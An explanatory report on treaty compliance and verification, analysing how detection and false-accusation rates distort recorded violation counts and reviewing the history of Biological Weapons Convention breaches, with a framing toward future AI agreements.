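# Treaty Compliance With and Without Verification: What the Record Implies for AI Agreements

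## What compliance base rates and treaty verification are

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, hold or use. Some let the parties check one another's compliance through inspectors, satellites or sealed cameras, while others rely on promises. Diplomats and scholars have debated for decades how much this checking matters. The debate now also applies to artificial intelligence, on which the United States and China made commitments in 2026.

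The record does not obviously show that verification improves compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has permanent inspectors, but *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) notes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since that year. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other's missile sites for 13 years. The United States later found Russia in violation over a missile tested after those inspections ended.

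States broke all three treaties, two that had inspectors and one that never did. That is nearly useless for forecasting because it leaves out how many states complied, for how long, and how many violations nobody noticed.

### Base rates, violations and verification

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters start from the base rate and then adjust for whatever is special about the case at hand. The base rate depends heavily on which reference class they choose. Someone forecasting compliance with a new treaty would get one rate from all arms control treaties since 1945 and a different rate from only treaties between rival great powers.

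A party commits a violation when it breaks a binding rule or a political commitment it has accepted. The U.S. government, which publishes the best-known list of violators, defines the term more narrowly. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) reserves "violation" for legally binding agreements and uses "adherence" where a commitment is only political. It also has a weaker category, "compliance concern", for suspected breaches where the facts or the law remain uncertain.

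The true rate of violation is the share of parties that violate a treaty, while the recorded rate is the share that outsiders know, or officials have judged, to be violating it. Only the recorded rate is available, and the public does not see all of it. The State Department warns that some of its findings may appear only in secret annexes.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Information counts as verification only if it comes through procedures that the agreement provides or protects. *Verification* (1985), Allan Krass's study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, separates verification in this sense from intelligence, which covers every way one state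 learns about another, and from espionage, which breaks international rules. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) therefore lacks verification, even though foreign intelligence services watch its parties. Krass admits that these categories overlap in practice, since evidence of a violation rarely comes only from devices built for verification.

### Levels of checking

Without verification, the parties have only each other's word and perhaps a way to complain. The BWC is close to this. Its parties can consult one another under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach under Article VI (United Nations, 2025), though Russia has a veto in the Council.

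Self-reporting adds a little information about compliance. BWC parties agreed in 1986 to file yearly reports, now due each 15 April, on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office. No inspector checks these reports. North Korea filed a blank form in 1990 and none since, the State Department reports, while Russia has regularly written "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence programmes.

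National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites, seismic stations, aircraft, and signals interception. Treaties make these tools a form of verification by protecting their use. Most of the pre-1985 arms control treaties that SIPRI reviewed forbid parties to interfere with one another's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. This level of verification was acceptable to governments that refused inspectors because no foreigner has to enter the country. Its weakness is that few states own such tools.

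In a routine inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a site on a schedule that the host knows in advance, usually to check it against the host's declarations. For example, American chemical companies above certain activity levels file annual declarations under the CWC and admit inspectors. Some treaties go further and station inspectors permanently, as the INF Treaty did at the gates of missile factories.

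A challenge inspection takes place when one party suspects another of a violation and requests an inspection. UNIDIR and VERTIC call it the most contentious type, since the request amounts to an accusation. It is also slower than its reputation suggests, because a treaty body may have to approve it, the team has to travel, and a host with something to hide can use paperwork to delay it.

The levels work best together, because a declaration gives inspectors something to test and an odd inspection result gives a party grounds for a challenge. Sorting treaties into "verified" and "unverified" therefore loses information. In April 2026, one team working with *AMC Data*, a collection of treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, tried to replace the two categories with a composite score of verification intensity.

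### The main agreements

The BWC, which has 189 parties, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it before the talks stopped in 2001. A working group has taken up verification again, and its last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

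The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to declare and destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections, and in July 2023 it verified that the United States had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile.

The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew.

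Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the end of 2024, 142 states had also brought into force an Additional Protocol that gives the agency's inspectors wider access.

The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped American and Soviet strategic missiles and missile defences. Each side relied on its own technical means to verify the other's compliance.

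New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and required both inspections and exchanges of data. It ran until February 2026, but by 2023 both governments had stopped sending the data.

This report also covers two sets of political commitments. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, European and Central Asian states and their partners exchange military data and accept visits. In 2015, the members of the United Nations called on one another to follow voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace, such as not damaging critical infrastructure, but they created no body to check compliance.

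### Why a violation rate depends on its denominator

For 2024, the State Department found two BWC parties, Russia and North Korea, in violation and listed China and Iran as concerns. Even if we count only Russia and North Korea as violators, the same facts produce very different rates.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate | Forecasting question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1 of 1 | 100% | Will at least one party ever break an agreement like this? |
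| Party | 2 of 189 | 1.1% | What share of the members is breaking it now? |
| Party-year, time in breach | about 88 of 6,700 | 1.3% | How likely is it that a given member was in breach in a given year? |
| Party-year, new violators | 2 in 6,700 | 0.03% | How likely is a given member to become a violator within a year? |

A party-year is one state bound by one agreement for one year. The total of 6,700 adds up every party's time in the BWC through the end of 2024, starting in March 1975, when the treaty took effect, or when the party joined, if later. Russia, counted together with the Soviet Union, accounts for almost 50 of those years and North Korea for almost 38. The third row assumes that both were in breach throughout. The last row needs even more care because, by the American account, North Korea already had biological weapons capabilities when it joined in 1987, so it was in breach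 from the start rather than after years of compliance.

Critics of the BWC can cite the 100% figure, while its defenders can cite 1.1%. CBW Events argues that biological weapons did not become widespread in the half-century after 1975, although many commentators had feared they would, and that the convention had a major part in this.

A breach rate per party can't be reliably converted into the chance that a treaty has a violator, because parties are not alike. If each party independently had a 1.1% chance of being in breach, the chance that at least one of *n* parties is in breach would be 1 − (1 − 0.011)^*n*, or about 2% for a treaty with two members and about 87% for one with 189. But the INF Treaty had two members and one of them broke it. Tuvalu and Nauru belong to the BWC, and nobody expects either to build a biological weapons plant. UNIDIR and VERTIC make a similar point about the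 NPT, where inspectors spend enormous resources on all the non-nuclear members although only a tiny minority might be likely to cheat. If, purely for illustration, 20 BWC parties had both the means and a motive, the rate among them would be 10%. That kind of figure is a better guide than 1.1% for an agreement among a handful of powerful states.

The numerator is no more certain. Adding the two "concerns" doubles the BWC rate to 2.1%. Arms Control Today reported that an earlier edition of the State Department's report, covering the period up to January 2004, named six states as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria. Cuba is no longer on the list. Syria has signed the BWC but never ratified it, so it should not count in either the numerator or the denominator.

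Who draws up the list also matters. The State Department found the United States in compliance with all of its obligations in 2024. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 findings as lacking conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. An accused government would be expected to say this, but independent critics have made the complaint too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The American list is still the most detailed public one, but it is one government's judgement, and so is any compliance rate computed from it.

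How the CWC compares with the BWC depends on these choices. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the State Department named four states (Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria) as failing to uphold their chemical weapons commitments in 2021. That is four of the CWC's 193 parties, also 2.1%. The CWC, which has inspectors, has twice the violation rate of the BWC, which has none, if only the two BWC findings are counted. The rates are the same if the two BWC concerns are counted as well, and neither comparison shows whether inspection works.

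### Secret programmes, late forms and disputed readings

Counts of violations often add together very different cases, so an administrative lapse can count as much as a weapons programme. The State Department assesses that North Korea has a dedicated national programme to make biological weapons. The Kyrgyz Republic has not submitted its Vienna Document data since 2014, and American officials responded by offering to help it build the capacity to do so.

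Missing paperwork can do harm, though. In 2022 Belarus failed to give accurate and timely notice of a concentration of Russian troops on its territory who were preparing to attack Ukraine. Iran has filed only two BWC reports since 2011, both incomplete, and the gaps make it harder to tell what its laboratories are doing. A sensible count records reporting failures separately, along with what each one might conceal.

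Other cases depend on what the treaty text means or how it applies. BWC parties may keep dangerous agents in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful justification, so the same toxin research can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Iran appears as a concern because American officials say they have difficulty separating its permitted work from work that the treaty would prohibit. The New START dispute is more purely legal. From 2023 the United States withheld data and refused to facilitate Russian inspections, and it classed this as a lawful countermeasure to Russian violations. Neither party was sending data, so whether to record one violator or two depends on whether one accepts the American legal argument.

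Breaches differ in gravity even within a single treaty. Arms Control Today reported a State Department finding that Russia had repeatedly used riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. The CWC forbids both this and keeping a hidden stock of nerve agent, but a state willing to do one may not be willing to do the other.

### Four ways verification can change the figures

Inspection raises the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers a violation within a stated period. It can therefore increase the recorded violation rate even when the true rate stays the same.

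Verification also changes how states behave. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even an imperfect system deters cheating, because a government planning to cheat cannot be certain how long it will go unnoticed. They add that verification can do little against a government that does not mind getting caught. Deterrence lowers both the true and the recorded rates of violation, while better detection raises the recorded rate. An inspected treaty could therefore show more violations than an uninspected one even though its parties commit fewer.

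Verification may also affect which treaties get signed and by whom. The prospect of credible checks attracts some states and deters others that intend to cheat or dislike intrusion. SIPRI found that the reason governments, almost always Western ones, most often gave for refusing to sign the treaties then under negotiation was that they could not verify them adequately. The resulting difference between groups of treaties is a selection effect. It comes from which agreements and members are in each group, and would exist even if inspectors did not influence anyone's conduct.

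Finally, verification can affect durability, meaning how long an agreement stays in force and keeps its members. Checks can prolong a treaty by reassuring the parties, or help to end it by exposing a breach. Both outcomes change the number of party-years counted, since a treaty stops adding them when it collapses. Record-keeping can stop even while a treaty is still in force. After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on observation flights, in 2020, the State Department said it would drop the treaty from its annual report. The remaining members were still bound by the treaty, but the report would not cover anything they did afterwards.

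## Why violations are undercounted when nobody inspects

Outsiders can count only the violations that somebody discovers, so compliance with a treaty that has no inspectors tends to look better than it is. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a blood test misses some infections and flags some healthy people, and their arithmetic also applies to treaties.

### From the true rate to the recorded rate

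Let π be the true violation rate and d the detection probability for a party that is breaking the treaty. Let f be the false-accusation rate, meaning the chance that a complying party ends up on the list of violators anyway. The recorded rate r is then

r = dπ + f(1 − π)

The term dπ is the share of parties that are on the list and belong there, and f(1 − π) is the share that are on it by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

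π = (r − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the estimator fails when d equals f. Violators and innocent parties would then be equally likely to be listed, so the list would carry no information about who cheats.

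Set f at zero for now, and suppose that inspectors raise the detection probability from 20% to 80%.

| Scenario | Treaty | True rate | Detection probability | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection leaves conduct unchanged | Uninspected | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| | Inspected | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Inspection deters cheating | Uninspected | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| | Inspected | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Suppose a violation is four times as likely to be recorded under an inspected treaty as under an uninspected one. If parties to both treaties cheat at the same rate, the inspected treaty looks four times worse. If inspection prevents three quarters of the cheating, the recorded rates are identical, and a reader could easily conclude that the inspectors achieved nothing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) makes a similar point about companies, where the number of violations a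 division reports to headquarters does not necessarily show how good the monitoring is.

An inspected treaty has a lower recorded violation rate only if inspection reduces cheating by a larger factor than it increases detection. By the State Department counts given earlier, the CWC's recorded rate is about twice the BWC's. If CWC inspectors double the chance of discovery, the true rates are about equal. If they quadruple it, the BWC's true rate is about twice the CWC's. Nobody knows the actual multiple, but it could be close to one, because victims of Russian and Syrian chemical attacks could report them without any inspector.

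### What the correction needs

The formula's accuracy depends on the values of d and f. Medical researchers estimate these values through validation studies, in which they test people whose condition they already know. Edwards and colleagues give an example from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the same kind of test had detected 94% of infections and correctly given negative results for 97% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

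No comparable validation study exists for treaties. It would need a group of states whose compliance was known for certain, and a count of how often the usual sources were right about them.

The estimate for the BWC depends heavily on the false accusation rate, f. The recorded rate is 1.1%, or two parties. If the detection probability, d, is 20% and there are no false accusations, the true rate is 5.3%, or ten parties. But if f is 1%, there would be roughly two false accusations, as many as were recorded, and the estimate falls to less than one party. If f is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Edwards and colleagues treat such impossible results as a sign that the assumed values of d and f cannot both be right.

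Studying more treaties would not solve the problem. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) shows that when a test's error rates are uncertain, testing more people can reduce the uncertainty of the prevalence estimate only so far. It also finds that when a condition is rare, the false-positive rate needs the most careful measurement. Secret weapons programmes are rare, and nobody has measured the corresponding rate of false accusations.

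The correction doesn't help when the list is empty. If r and f are both zero, the estimated true rate is zero whether d is 80% or 2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, describes this problem in a checker that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The checker flagged nothing in one batch, so reweighting its output could not recover the true failure rate.

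### What a clean record is worth

An empty list still tells a forecaster something, though how much depends on how hard anyone was looking. Suppose that the forecaster starts with a probability p that a party is cheating, and that a cheater has a chance d of exposure each year. After n years without a discovery, Bayes' rule gives

P(cheating) = p(1 − d)^*n* / [p(1 − d)^*n* + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that the party cheats and escapes notice every year. The denominator adds the chance that it complies. Starting from p = 30%, which might suit a party with both the means and a motive, the formula gives:

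| Years without a discovery | Chance of cheating if yearly detection is 5% | Chance of cheating if yearly detection is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 13% | under 0.01% |

One year without a detected violation under strong monitoring is as much evidence of compliance as ten such years under weak monitoring. If monitors had a 40% chance of detecting cheating each year, a forecaster would need about 8 years without a detection to put the chance of cheating below 1%. With a 5% chance, the forecaster would need about 74 years, which is longer than the 51 years the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force.

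These figures make a clean record look more reassuring than it is, because they treat each year as an independent chance of discovery. In practice, a hiding place that worked last year will probably work again. Suppose half of all cheaters hide too well ever to be found, while the other half face the 40% yearly risk of detection. After ten years without a detected violation, the chance of cheating is then 18% instead of 0.3%. Inspecting the same declared sites every year would produce this pattern, because repeat visits reveal little about undeclared sites.

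### Discovery delay

When the yearly chance of detection is low, violations also stay hidden longer. If the chance is 40% a year, the average violation is discovered after two and a half years, compared with 20 years if the chance is 5%.

Recent years always appear to have fewer violations than they did, because violations take time to discover. If one new violation begins every year and each has a 5% yearly chance of discovery, a violation that began ten years ago has a 40% chance of having been found, compared with 5% for one that began a year ago. A chart of known violations by starting date would slope down towards the present, as if compliance were improving, even though it had not changed. The decline is more gradual and covers more years for uninspected treaties, so comparing the last five years of an inspected treaty with the last five of an uninspected one favours the uninspected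 one.

The INF Treaty is a well-documented example. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), written by the State Department official then responsible for arms control, gives the chronology. Russia probably began covert development of its forbidden missile by the mid-2000s and started flight tests in 2008. In each of its compliance reports from 2010 to 2013, the State Department wrote that no INF issues had come up. American officials confronted Russia privately in May 2013 and announced a violation in 2014. Anyone who calculated a violation rate in 2012 would have counted Russia as compliant in years that now count as violations.

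Part of the delay in such cases occurs because governments do not immediately publish everything they learn. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that an American official had released new details of a disputed Chinese nuclear test said to have taken place in 2020.

One remedy is to leave the most recent years out of the calculation, but for an uninspected treaty that could mean discarding most of the data. Another is to divide the number of known violations from each year by the share of that year's violations that observers should have found by now, which again requires a value for d.

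### Estimating detection from the data

Economists can estimate d without a validation study. Feinstein developed the method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) and applied it to American tax audits in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). It uses two equations. One uses characteristics such as income and business ownership to predict whether and how much a taxpayer evades. The other uses the complexity of the return and the identity and grade of the auditor to predict how much of the evasion the auditor finds.

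The equations are combined in the probability of a clean audit, which is the chance that the taxpayer was honest plus the chance that the taxpayer cheated and the auditor missed it. A computer then searches for the values that make the whole set of audit results most probable. Feinstein estimated that the average auditor detected about half of all evasion, and that total evasion in 1985 was 1.96 times the amount detected, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.49 on that multiplier.

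The method can separate evasion from detection because auditors differ. If one auditor finds evasion on 8% of returns and a colleague finds it on 4% of very similar ones, the gap must come from the auditors. This shows only that the first auditor detects twice as much evasion as the second, and both could still be poor at detecting it. The estimated absolute detection rate depends on the mathematical form the researcher assumes for the two equations, and Feinstein himself urged caution about it. He also assumed that auditors never find evasion where there is none, which amounts to setting f to zero.

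The approach requires a lot of data. Feinstein had individual audit records from two tax years, with 43 auditors in each who had handled at least 15 cases in the sample. *Gains, Claims and Pains* (Cohen 2007), which took up the same approach for American workplace safety inspections, lists too few data points and too little variation among the conditions that make estimation fail.

In arms control, known violators number in the dozens at most, and a single government produces most of the public judgements. Intelligence agencies also watch most closely the states they already suspect, so detection is highest where cheating is most likely, and a model that treats detection and cheating as independent will give wrong estimates. The approach cannot produce a detection probability for secret weapons programmes, but it might work on a narrower question with many similar visits, such as whether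 different inspection teams find accounting errors at different rates in declared nuclear plants.

### How the State Department judges compliance

That single government is the American one, so its yearly compliance report in effect supplies r. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the President to send the report to Congress by 15 April. The Secretary of State prepares it with the intelligence chief's agreement, after consulting the defence and energy departments and the country's most senior military officer. If the President misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must submit a separate assessment by 15 June. The latest public edition, from April 2025, covers 2024. The government does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so there are no public American findings for 2025.

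The U.S. State Department's report gives no probabilities, so readers have to guess the strength of any wording that falls between a clear finding of violation and a clear finding of compliance. In the 2025 edition, the department wrote that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma (Myanmar) had violated the NPT in 2024, but that it remained concerned about past nuclear work. Rosa Hernández and Quinn reported that, in the edition covering 2021, the department could not conclude whether China had met all its chemical weapons obligations.

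Changes in the wording of findings can change a count of violators even if conduct stays the same. According to Ford, the department found Russia in violation of the CWC in 2003 and 2005 because its declarations were incomplete. In 2010 it said only that it was "unable to ascertain" whether they were complete. It again found Russia in violation after a Russian nerve agent attack in Britain in 2018. A count based only on firm findings would include Russia, drop it and include it again, although the department never concluded in between that Russia had corrected its declarations.

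The reports' coverage also changes, so a trend line through them would partly reflect editorial decisions. The reports began in 1984 and at first covered only the Soviet Union, and a 1994 law extended them to other countries. The section on biological weapons covered only Russia in 2018 and added profiles of other states in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Washington Times (2026) noted in May that the 2024 and 2025 editions left out Chinese missile proliferation, though other State Department reports from those years still described Chinese companies supplying missile technology.

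Some gaps in the public list come from the law, which covers only agreements in which the United States takes part and so excludes the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The law also lets officials keep some findings in classified annexes, so the public list can include fewer violations than the government believes have occurred. Another rule raises the count of concerns by requiring the department to keep discussing each significant issue until it is resolved. That is why the 2025 edition still included doubts about Burma dating from 2011 and 2012.

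Critics on opposite sides accuse the department of letting policy shape its findings. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. It also pointed out that the report omitted an American plan for a new nuclear cruise missile, which would have broken a pledge the United States made in the early 1990s. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*, a critique of the 2012 edition, complained that the Obama administration's report was a third as long as the 2005 edition and that American governments had a long history of tolerating Russian violations. The Federation's charge implies that f is too high and Heritage's implies that d is too low, though both could be right about different years.

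Politics also makes it harder to judge Ford's main conclusion, that Moscow cheats more when relations with Washington are bad. The reports contain more Soviet and Russian violations from tense periods, but tension gives American officials reasons to look harder and to publish what they find. The reports could show this pattern even if the rate of cheating stayed constant.

Accused governments have confirmed some of the department's important accusations. The department said for years that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually admitted "a clear violation". In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme. But while a confession can confirm an accusation, a denial can't refute one, because innocent and guilty governments both deny wrongdoing.

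### False accusations

In 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft, and an American laboratory had reported toxins in a few samples. The 1984 compliance report concluded that the Soviet Union had been involved in the use of toxins.

The physical evidence did not support the charge. British government chemists found no toxins in the samples they tested. The yellow spots were mostly pollen, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues matched them to the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms. American investigators who later went back to the refugees could not corroborate the early testimony. The United States has never withdrawn the charge and a few scholars still defend it, but most scientists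 who have examined the samples reject it.

The 1984 report made this accusation alongside a true charge, that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The report was right about the Soviet Union if we count violating parties, but if we count individual charges, it was right about one and probably wrong about the other. The false-accusation rate therefore depends on what we count, as the violation rate does.

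The error over Iraq was larger. Before the invasion of March 2003, the American and British governments asserted that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, in defiance of the Security Council. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The team found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991.

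Iraq was easy to misjudge because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, run a secret nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors throughout the 1990s. Analysts took missing records as a sign of hidden weapons. A false accusation is probably much more likely against a secretive state with a history of violations than against an open one, so using a single value of f for all parties is a simplification.

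Inspectors did supply contrary evidence in time. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway. But inspection can lower f as well as raise d, because it gives an innocent government a way to show that an accusation is wrong. There was no such way in the yellow rain case. United Nations experts could not get into the areas of the alleged attacks and reached no firm conclusion, and outside scientists took several years to establish what the spots were.

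## Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force for half a century without inspectors. At least three members have violated it, and the two longest violations stayed hidden for more than a decade. The convention's record is therefore a test of how well outsiders detect cheating when a treaty gives them no right to inspect.

### What the treaty bans

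Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. Article II requires parties to destroy any of these prohibited items they already have or convert them to peaceful use. The convention does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The convention does not expressly ban using biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already done that.

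The treaty has no inspectorate partly because neither superpower wanted one in 1971. The United States had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969 and destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. President Nixon's advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States saw little to lose if others cheated. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors in principle. An earlier British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the American and Soviet drafts omitted this provision and left complaints to the Security Council.

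### The protocol that failed in 2001

Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded the parties to try again, and from 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random. Any party could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

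The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and that visits would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Supporters thought that having to lie in a formal declaration, and then to visitors, would make a hidden programme harder to run, though they did not expect visits to find every one. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary by a long-time observer of BWC meetings, notes that the United States hesitated to engage on verification for the next quarter-century.

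### Complaints and declarations

Governments have rarely used the complaint procedures, and never against a state later shown to have had a programme. Parties have held two formal consultative meetings under Article V, one in 1997 after Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and one in 2022 after Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting reached an agreed conclusion. Russia then took its case to the Security Council under Article VI, the only time any party has done so. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while three members voted against it and ten abstained.

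The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of its own programme. Western governments would also have had to reveal intelligence sources to make their case. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to investigate a government that stockpiles weapons without using them.

More parties now file the voluntary yearly declarations. The U.S. State Department counted more than 110 submissions in 2024, when the convention had 186 parties. But filing one is weak evidence of compliance. China has filed every year since 1989 without mentioning the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where American officials believe it once produced biological weapons. Russia has never disclosed its defence ministry's biological sites.

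### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the effort just as it was joining the convention. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and drug factories that secretly did weapons work for the military. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and, according to the Arms Control Association, turned smallpox, plague, anthrax and several other diseases into weapons.

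The first strong clue to a Soviet violation came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter publicly in March 1980, but they could not prove it. Some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, who had discredited the yellow rain accusation.

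Matthew Meselson at first thought tainted meat could plausibly have caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed, but he changed his mind after leading a team there in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had spent their days in early April 1979 in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and tainted meat would not have produced that pattern of human and animal deaths.

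Two insiders described the Soviet biological weapons programme to Western governments. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Until then Western governments had not known how large the programme was or that it was hidden in civilian institutes. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, and a joint team visited four sites in January 1991, although Soviet officials restricted what it could see. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

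President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in January 1992. His confession, the accounts of two senior witnesses and the physical evidence from Sverdlovsk make this the most certain violation in the convention's history. What happened afterwards is less certain. Russia agreed later that year to let British and American experts visit its biological sites, but never opened the military ones, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

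### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa's military began Project Coast in 1981, six years after the country ratified the convention. An army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, grew anthrax and other germs and prepared poisoned cigarettes and chocolates to kill the government's opponents. The government wound the project down in the early 1990s. American and British diplomats, who had learned of the programme through intelligence, confronted the government about it in April 1994.

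The public heard the details only because police arrested Basson in 1997 for allegedly selling drugs and found trunks full of project documents. Scientists from the project testified to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission the following year. The documents and testimony leave little doubt about what the laboratory made, although the military called the project defensive and a court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002. Coast was much smaller than the Soviet programme and seems to have aimed at assassination rather than war, but its products included poisoned chocolates, which have no peaceful justification under Article I.

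Iraq is harder to classify because it signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire terms obliged it to. Before ratification, a signatory must not undermine a treaty's purpose, but the treaty's obligations do not bind it. Iraqi work on biological weapons started in the 1970s, lapsed, and resumed in the mid-1980s. By January 1991, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

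In 1991 the Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with wide powers to search. Iraq told them that it had done only research. They then found that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and could not say where much of this material had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Inspectors demolished the main factory, Al Hakam, in 1996. The evidence for the programme is about as strong as in the Soviet case, but Iraq made its weapons before it became a party to the convention. As a party, it breached the convention by hiding the factory and the rest of the programme from 1991 onwards.

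### How long discovery took

| Country | Breach as a party began | Outsiders had firm evidence | Delay | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | March 1975 | October 1989 | 14½ years | Defector |
| South Africa | 1981 | By April 1994 | About 13 years | Foreign intelligence |
| Iraq | June 1991 | July 1995 | 4 years | UN inspectors |

The two programmes that faced no inspectors lasted about 14 years on average before outsiders had firm evidence, which implies a yearly detection probability of roughly 7%. With only two cases, that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and it is probably too high because it leaves out programmes that nobody ever discovered. The United States had grounds to suspect the Soviet Union sooner, within five years, and formally accused it in January 1984, after nine.

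Iraq's shorter delay fits the idea that inspection speeds up discovery, but the comparison overstates how much inspection would normally help. Iraq had just lost a war, was under sanctions and had to accept searches that no government would accept in an ordinary treaty, and inspectors still needed four years to uncover its program.

By the time the diplomats approached South Africa, it had already closed its programme, so discovery came too late to stop it. No declaration under the BWC revealed the violation in any of the three cases.

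### The 2025 findings

The State Department's 2025 report, which covers 2024, places four countries in two grades.

| Country | Grade | What the department concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation of Articles I and II | It "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" |
| North Korea | Violation of Articles I and II | It "has an offensive BW program" |
| Iran | Concern under Article I | It "has not abandoned its intention" to research biological agents for offensive purposes |
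| China | Concern under Article I; no determination under Article II | Its past work included toxin research with possible military uses, and it may not have eliminated its old programme |

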